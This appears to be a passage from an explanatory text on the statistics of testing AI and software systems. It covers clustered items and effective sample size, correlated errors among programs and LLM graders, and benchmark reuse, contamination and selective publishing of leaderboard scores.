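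The forecasts also assume that the questions in use resemble those in the test, but people who want harmful answers will change their questions when the first ones fail. And a company whose model answers a billion questions would have to extrapolate much further than Jones and colleagues could check, though they think this would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Going from 90,000 questions to a billion is a factor of about 11,000, and the real trend could easily depart from a line fitted to ten points over that range.

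### Evidence about where failures lie

Test results may not show that a claim about where failures occur is wrong. Suppose the hospital's program also fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary scans. Its true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000, but the 500 ordinary scans in the test have a 95% chance of showing no failures. If so, the hospital would still estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14%.

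In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) showed this on a mathematical example with two separate failure regions. A simple version of importance sampling found only one region and underestimated the failure rate by about 50%, although its calculated error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting underestimated the rate by 30% to 40%.

Testers can reduce this risk by reserving some trials for inputs they expect to be safe, as Kim and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both did. But the rule of three applies to those trials too. The hospital's 500 clean ordinary scans give an upper limit of 0.6%, 60 times its estimated failure rate. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean scans, as many as an ordinary test would need.

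Arief and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound by assuming that any case more extreme than a failure is also a failure. For instance, if a car crashes when the car ahead brakes hard, it would also crash if the car ahead braked harder. The method still relies on an assumption about where failures lie, but engineers may be able to defend it on physical grounds.

Simulated tests need evidence that the simulator is realistic. Liu and colleagues ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. To support the simulator, they report that its simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the team had adjusted how often simulated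 drivers make mistakes until the crashes matched real statistics, which makes the agreement weaker evidence of realism. The team also gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it, so the test could not reveal failures to see a car or a pedestrian.

The accelerated methods have mostly been checked at failure rates that researchers could also measure by brute force. Feng and colleagues confirmed their result with 141 million ordinary simulated drives, and Jones and colleagues confirmed theirs by generating 90,000 more questions. Butler and Finelli described a similar limit for models of redundant software. Experiments at moderate failure rates can show that such a model is wrong, but not that it will stay accurate at rates too low to test.

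This matters less when the result is bad. Even if Autoware's estimated crash rate were ten times too high, the program would still be about 100 times more dangerous than a human driver. The test also revealed that Autoware could get stuck in a small roundabout when another car edged in. Liu and colleagues reported the bug and the developers fixed it, without anyone needing to know how often it would happen on real roads.

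## Why a thousand test items may count as a hundred

Test items often come in groups, and a model's result on one item tends to match its results on the others in the group. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong. A developer may turn one maths problem into 30 by changing the names and numbers, and a model that knows the method will usually solve nearly all of them. If a patient's unusual anatomy confuses a model, the model may misread all ten scans of that patient. A chatbot that misunderstands a question may misunderstand it each time someone repeats it.

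Statisticians call these groups clusters. The effective sample size of a clustered test is the number of independent trials that would give as much information. It can be far smaller than the number of items.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the outcomes in a cluster are. If each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0, ρ is the correlation between two trials from the same cluster. When ρ is 0, one trial's result gives no information about the other's, and when ρ is 1, all trials in a cluster succeed or fail together. When each cluster has its own failure rate and its trials are otherwise independent, ρ is the variance of those rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate.

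Suppose a test has k clusters of m trials each. One trial has a variance of p(1 − p), and two trials from the same cluster have a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the number of failures in a cluster adds up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent trials would have a variance of mp(1 − p), so clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This factor is the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size:

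km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For example, suppose a model answers 3,000 maths questions without a failure, and the questions are 30 variants of each of 100 templates.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% ceiling on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3% |

Adding variants soon stops helping much. If ρ is 0.5, 100 templates with two variants each are equivalent to 133 independent trials. With 30 variants each, they are equivalent to 194, and adding more can never raise the total above 200. Writing another 100 templates with 30 variants each would double the effective sample size.

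### Clean records and the beta-binomial model

The design effect is only a rough guide when a test shows no failures. It describes the variance of the failure count, but the zero-failure bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, which can differ greatly between two models with the same ρ.

Suppose a model fails half the time on a few bad templates and never on the others, which makes ρ about 0.5. Thirty variants would almost certainly expose a bad template, so a test with no failures puts a ceiling of 3% on the share of bad templates and 1.5% on the failure rate, which matches the table. But ρ is also about 0.5 if half the failures come from templates on which the model always fails and the other half are spread evenly over the rest. Thirty variants per template would soon reveal some of the scattered failures, so the ceiling after a test with no failures is only 0.19%. When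 failures are rare and ρ is correct, the ceiling calculated from the design effect is cautious, and sometimes much higher than it needs to be.

A beta-binomial model makes an assumption about the whole spread of failure rates, not just ρ. It gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The average failure rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that m variants of one template all succeed is

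[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)].

For 100 templates, the tester raises this to the power of 100 and solves for the average failure rate that makes the result 5%. If ρ is 0.5, the ceiling is about 0.75%, half the ceiling that the design effect gives.

The tester still needs a value for ρ but can't estimate it from a clean record, because the results don't vary. An earlier version's failures on the same templates might give a reasonable estimate. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count templates instead of questions.

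Bowyer and colleagues put a prior on ρ as well as on the model's accuracy. With their prior for ρ, which averages about 0.6, the 3,000 clean answers give a 95% chance that the failure rate is below about 1.7%. In their simulations of clustered questions, this was the only method whose intervals contained the true accuracy as often as they should at every sample size. But the method had an advantage, because they drew the simulated models from the same prior that it assumes.

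### Clustered standard errors

When a test does produce some failures, the results themselves show how much the clusters matter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data such as pupils grouped in schools. If s̄ is the average score and s_i is the score on question i, the formula is

(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × the sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

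where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. A pair adds to the error if both scores are above average or both are below, and reduces it if one is above and the other below. If the questions in each cluster are unrelated, these terms roughly cancel. The analyst doesn't have to choose a value for ρ or make all the clusters the same size.

Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The square of the ratio between them is the design effect, and dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number of questions.

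| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

On DROP, 1,000 questions therefore count as about 107. The reduction is much smaller for RACE-H, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage. For MGSM, the ratio implies that ρ is about 0.28, so a model that solves a problem in one language often fails on it in another. These figures could differ for other models, since ρ depends on the model as well as the questions.

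Clustered standard errors can still be much too small when there are few clusters. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) simulated clustered data and counted how often 95% intervals for the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, contained the true value. With 25 clusters and a correlation of 0.8 between any two members of a cluster, the true value fell inside 13% of the intervals that ignored clustering and 47% of those that allowed for it. With 200 clusters and a correlation of 0.5, the figures were 35% and 87%. If every answer is right, the clustered and ordinary standard errors are both zero.

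*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to many language models by fitting a single statistical model to all their results. The statistical model assumes the same correlation within every cluster. Where some passages have nearly identical questions and others don't, Miller's formula is safer because it uses the observed pairs directly.

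### Repeated runs and new items

Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, its score on a test depends on the luck of each run as well as the luck of which questions are in the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. If a tester asks n independent questions K times each, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n,

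where V is the variance of the model's chance of success from one question to another, and W is the average variance between runs on the same question. More runs reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both.

Miller considers a case where the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Asking four times as many questions once each would cut it by three quarters, with the same number of answers as asking each original question four times.

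The difference can be much larger when failures are rare. Suppose one model always fails on 1 prompt in 100 and never on the others, while another has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt. Both have a 1% failure rate and a 37% chance of passing 100 different prompts. But if the tester runs one randomly chosen prompt 100 times, the first model has a 99% chance of passing every run. With ten prompts run ten times each, its chance is still 90%.

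Repeated runs make sense if new items are expensive or the tester cares only about the existing items. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Running a model many times on the 15 problems of the AIME competition can show quite precisely how well it does on those 15, but the spread between runs gives no information about how it would do on next year's problems.

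Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also reduces the variation between runs, but Miller advises against it unless the model will also be used at the lower temperature. In the example with evenly spread chances, suppose each question has two possible answers. At zero temperature, the model always gives the answer it used to give more often, so its chance of success on each question becomes either 0 or 100%. All the variation is then between questions, V triples to 1/4, and averaging over runs no longer helps.

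Two models are easier to compare when they tend to fail the same questions, because comparing their results question by question then removes much of the variation caused by question difficulty. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that an ordinary comparison can detect a difference between two models scoring around 50% only if it is at least about 11 percentage points. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. This helps a buyer choose the better model, but it doesn't show whether either is reliable enough.

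### Programs that fail together

Checkers can also be less independent than they seem. The voting systems that Butler and Finelli discussed are much safer than a single program only if separately written programs rarely make the same mistake. Some engineers proposed testing software by running two versions and accepting any output on which both versions agreed, but this method depends on the same assumption.

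Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this in the mid-1980s. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

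Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults affected more than one program. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways that three points can lie in a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 37 times and another 231 times, including every time the first did.

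Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

chance that both fail = p² + the variance of θ,

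where p is the average failure rate of a single program. The failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult. Since some inputs are nearly always harder than others, independence is the exception.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent. With three programs and a majority vote, the system fails on about 280 inputs in a million, compared with 3 under independence. Voting still reduces failures, but by a factor of less than four. The mathematics is the same as for clustered questions, with each input as a cluster and the programs as the trials in it, and here ρ is about 0.1.

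On an input where more than half of all programs would fail, adding versions makes the vote worse.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents used 23 models and wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. The most common fault was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. The reported totals imply that 18 of the programs failed on the same 419 tests.

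Ron and colleagues emphasise that voting still worked. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other 47 failed about 173 times each on average. Much of the benefit of voting therefore came from outvoting one program that more testing would have caught anyway. If the failures had been independent, a majority vote among three would have failed about 0.3 times on average.

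*Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes from earlier research that using different versions of a program clearly helps, but that there is no agreement on how much. To support a safety claim, testers therefore have to measure the failure rate of the voting system itself.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Many developers now use language models to grade other models, sometimes in panels. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share mistakes.

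*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models and found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

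Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on a wrong answer to about 0.3% of questions, and 0.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. Now suppose the second model gets half of the first model's missed questions wrong and, when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would then agree on a wrong answer to 3% of questions, and 3.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

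If a developer checked the first model against the second and retrained the first until the two always agreed, the record would show no errors, but the first model could still be wrong on those 3% of questions.

The formula for the effective number of questions also gives the effective number of graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise the effective number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected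 number below one.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If 52 people chose one answer and 48 chose another, nine models that chose the second have not clearly failed. But the panel was also worth only about two graders on a different task, where the models had to pick the better of two responses.

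Voting may not even beat the best member of the panel. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because someone without the right answers can't be sure which model is best.

Shared mistakes also bias the scores that models give each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model grading others overrates less accurate models, because it accepts mistakes it would have made itself, and underrates more accurate ones, because it marks their correct answers as wrong. In an example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model graded a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model, from another company, as 67%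 correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine graders, models more similar to the grader received higher marks, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy.

A developer can test a pair of graders by planting failures, as the hospital did with its radiologists, and counting how many get past both. If each grader catches all of 29 planted failures, the 95% upper bound on each one's miss rate is 10%. Multiplying the two bounds suggests that at most 1% of failures get past both, but that holds only if the graders miss failures independently. Showing the 1% bound without assuming independence takes 299 planted failures, each caught by at least one grader.

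## What happens to a benchmark score when the benchmark is reused

A model's first score on a holdout set may overstate or understate its accuracy by chance, but it isn't biased, because nobody used those items to build or choose the model. Once a developer changes the model to improve the score, part of any improvement may come from luck with those particular items, so the new score will tend to be too high. Retesting on the same items after such changes is called adaptive reuse. A model that has become better at the test items than at similar items has overfitted to the test.

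### Models fixed in advance

A developer can safely test many models on the same items if all the models existed before anyone saw a score. For one model and n independent items, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score is wrong by more than ε to 2e^(−2ε²n). For k models, the chance that at least one score is that far out is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take this bound as their starting point. Setting it equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of error that covers all k scores at once with probability 1 − δ:

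√(ln(2k/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 items and δ at 0.05, the margins are as follows.

| Models tested | Margin of error for all scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points |

Choosing the best of many fixed models therefore does little harm, provided the buyer knows how many were tried. In the earlier example, a company tried 100 versions of its scan program on the same 1,000 scans and sold one with ten failures. A hospital that knew about the other 99 could divide its 5% chance of error by 100 and calculate a 99.95% ceiling instead of a 95% one. This would raise the ceiling from 1.7% to about 2.5%, which is above the program's true failure rate of 2%.

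### Models built from earlier scores

The bound fails when earlier scores shape later models. Suppose a developer has a yes-or-no test of 10,000 items and 1,000 programs that guess at random. Each program scores close to 50%, typically about 0.4 points above or below. The developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below half, which raises the programs' average on this test to 50.4%. The programs then vote on each item. The right answer leads by an average of 8 votes, while chance moves the lead by about 32 votes in either direction. The majority is therefore right on about 60% of these items, though it would be right on only half of new ones.

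In general, k guessers and n items produce a false gain of about √(k/n)/π, as long as k is much smaller than n. Quadrupling the number of guessers doubles the gain. Blum and Hardt describe a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring guessers instead of reversing them. With the same numbers, that version would reach about 57%.

The developer tested 1,001 models, counting the final vote. The margin for 1,001 models fixed in advance is 2.3 points, but the final vote depended on the guessers' scores. The developer could have reversed any combination of the 1,000 guessers, so 2^1000 votes were possible. Sterkenburg explains that a guarantee for a model selected using data has to cover every model that could have been selected. For 2^1000 models, the formula gives a margin of about 19 points, which includes the 10-point error.

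An analyst who is trying to be careful can still make the same mistake by using one holdout set both to choose attributes and to test the classifier built from them. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and put half of the cases in a holdout set. Their imaginary analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the training data and showed a similar correlation in the holdout set. She then combined the 500 strongest into a simple classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new cases, because the labels were random.

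### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, a holdout set that the analyst can query only through a program. For each model, the program compares the training score with the holdout score. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy scores, the program stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single item has much influence on its answers. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member.

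In the simulation with random labels, the reusable holdout prevented overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than the simulation used. To guarantee 1,000 answers that are all within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 17 million holdout items. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, 530 items would be enough. They note that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used less cautious ones.

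Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits competitions, where participants mainly want to know whether they have improved. The leaderboard publishes a participant's first score and changes it only when a later score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. If the margin is 1 point, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models the participant submits. Most of the random guessers in the attack would produce no new information. In a more practical version, the margin is roughly the standard error of the difference between the new model's score and the previous best.

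Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 items. An ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of that many random guesses. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. There was little overfitting to prevent in that competition, and the Ladder did little harm, producing almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

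The Ladder's guarantee is also weak for tests of ordinary size. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, it ensures only that the best published score is within about 16 points of the truth, which is worse than the 10-point error from the attack. The case for using the Ladder therefore rests mostly on the simulations. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that participants can still overfit severely under the Ladder when the test set is small, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that organisers need proportionally more items when a participant has many accounts.

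### Rebuilding two famous tests

By 2019, researchers had been competing for about a decade on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, and many had tuned their models directly on the test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new images, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, collected by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. For the best ImageNet model, the drop was about as large as the previous five years of improvement on the benchmark.

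| Model | Failure rate on the original test | Failure rate on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Random features (an older method) on CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 26.9% |
| Best on ImageNet | 17.1% | 27.8% |
| AlexNet (2012) on ImageNet | 43.5% | 56.0% |

These drops were smaller for models that scored higher on the old tests. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If overfitting had caused the drops, later models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one, because they had more chances to adapt to the old one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could still have added about the same number of points to every model's drop.

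"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that models scored lower on new test images probably because the images were slightly harder, not because the original test had been reused. Paid annotators said whether each candidate image showed the object in its label, and three new ImageNet tests were built from the same pool based on the share who said yes. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2 points higher on the test that used the images with the highest shares, 3 points lower on the one that required at least 70% agreement, and 12 points lower on the one meant to match the original test's levels of agreement.

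*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the matched images were harder. It compares the matching to flipping two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, the two piles will match perfectly on the recorded flips, but the fair coins will still land heads only half the time on average in later flips. Recht and colleagues had measured agreement with only about ten annotators per image, and the new candidates were generally worse than the images in the original test. A high measured agreement was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a new image than for an original one.

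Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 annotators and found average agreement of 85% for the original test and 81% for the new one. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Overfitting might account for some of the remainder, but so might other differences between the images.

The old tests worked well for choosing between models, since the best models stayed near the top on the new images, but much less well for estimating a failure rate. The best CIFAR-10 model failed nearly three times as often there, and it makes little difference to a user whether those extra failures came from overfitting or from slightly harder photographs.

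### What Kaggle competitions showed

Kaggle offers a cleaner test of overfitting because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, but private scores determine the winner. If the split is random, neither part is systematically harder, so a consistent gap between the two scores suggests that participants have overfitted to the public part.

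In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a team that led the public ranking fell to eighth in the final ranking. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its model semi-automatically to raise its public score.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found that overfitting to a reused test set was unusual. The study examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the four largest that scored models by accuracy (one had more than 35,000 submissions), public and private scores were close. Among the top tenth of submissions, two of the four competitions showed a gap of about 1 point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher.

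Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps, but all five had unusual test sets. One did not split its data randomly, and three had a public or private part with at most 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so its effective sample size was much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, also found that public and private scores generally moved in parallel.

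This evidence is reassuring about the kind of reuse that Kaggle allows. Kaggle hides the answers and limits how often participants can submit, which many benchmarks do not do. A gap of 1 point is also small for a model that is right 80% of the time, but it would mean that a model that appears to fail on 1% of cases actually fails on 2%.

### Why there was less overfitting than expected

The random guessers scored so well because the developer learned from every score, including the bad ones. Real developers mostly keep a change if it improves the score and drop it otherwise. Blum and Hardt point out that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

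Real models are also much more alike than random guessers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If a test happens to be easy for one model, it's probably easy for the others too, so testing 66 similar models gives far fewer than 66 separate chances of a lucky score. Although shared mistakes make a panel of models less useful as a check, they allow a test set to be reused more times before its scores become unreliable.

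Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models, all chosen before testing, researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images with 95% confidence that every score was within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The ordinary method, using exact probabilities, allowed about 257,000 models of average accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between models allowed about four times as many.

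None of this rules out deliberate overfitting. A participant who tries to extract the answers can do what the random guessers did, and an automated search through thousands of variants might do it by accident.

### When the test is in the training data

A language model can overfit to a benchmark without ever being tested on it. Developers train these models on large parts of the public web, which contain many benchmark questions and their answers. The bounds for repeated testing do not cover this problem, called contamination, because a large model can memorise the answers.

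Removing exact copies of the test from the training data isn't enough to make a benchmark score trustworthy. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4, the leading model at the time, on several benchmarks. The usual searches for overlapping text did not detect the reworded questions.

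Fresh questions can reveal whether reuse has inflated a benchmark's scores. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote about 1,200 new problems, without help from language models, to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. For a model that gets about 80% right, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 3 points only one time in 20. Models that were more likely to generate the original problems word for word tended to have larger gaps. But many of the leading models showed little or no drop, so their ability to solve such problems did not come from having seen the originals in training.

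Organisers have also retired tests. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, replaced all six benchmarks on its Open LLM Leaderboard. It said some benchmarks had become too easy, some contained errors, and some newer models showed signs of contamination.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a leading test made up of 500 real programming tasks, in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The company's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed. At least 59% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests or descriptions. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original programmers' fixes from memory. A faulty test that rejects other correct solutions will still accept the original fix, so a model that remembered the fix could pass where a better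 programmer would fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025. Part of it uses private code from start-ups, which should not be in any model's training data. In Scale AI's first results, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks but about 15% of the private ones. Contamination could explain part of that gap, but the private code may also be harder to work with, just as the new ImageNet photographs were harder to classify.

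Private tests are harder to contaminate but also harder to check, because outsiders can't look for mistakes in an unpublished answer key. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their methods. A test also stops being fully private once a company runs its model on the questions using its own servers, because the company then has a copy of them.

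### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer who never trains on a test can still mislead people by publishing only the best of several scores. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, using a method similar to chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

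*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

To show that the practice could inflate scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four models from other developers ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the expected statistical noise. This is correct, since each score had a margin of about 21 points, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. With margins of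 that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high, enough to raise its expected win rate against an equally good model from 50% to 53%.

The two sides also disagreed about the likely size of the effect. LMArena put the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested a much larger gain, although their paper gives it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily.

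If the 27 versions really differ in quality, choosing the highest score also tends to select a better model, and LMArena argues that helping companies do this is good. Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some of that 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality, but a buyer who sees only the higher score can't tell how much.

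LMArena pointed out that new votes after a model's release gradually remove the effect of luck. If the old votes stay in the average, though, 2,000 new votes would reduce an 11-point error only to about 7 points. A score based on the new votes alone would not have this error. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three.

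"The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that companies with more models on Chatbot Arena collect more of its users' questions, which they can use for training. In the paper's experiment, training a model with 70% of its examples from Chatbot Arena raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result might not carry over to votes by people. Even so, the experiment suggests that a model can become much better at one kind of test without becoming much better in general.

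Developers can also choose among ways of running a test. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that was perhaps justifiable but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long debated whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating one, that is, from being built to fit a result its author already knew. Holdout testing is based on the view that prediction gives more support, since 99% accuracy on new items counts for much more than 99% accuracy on the training data.

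A result that was known before a theory was proposed can still be strong evidence for it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the extra shift in 1915, and he had not adjusted any number in the theory to produce it. Physicists count this as strong evidence for the theory.

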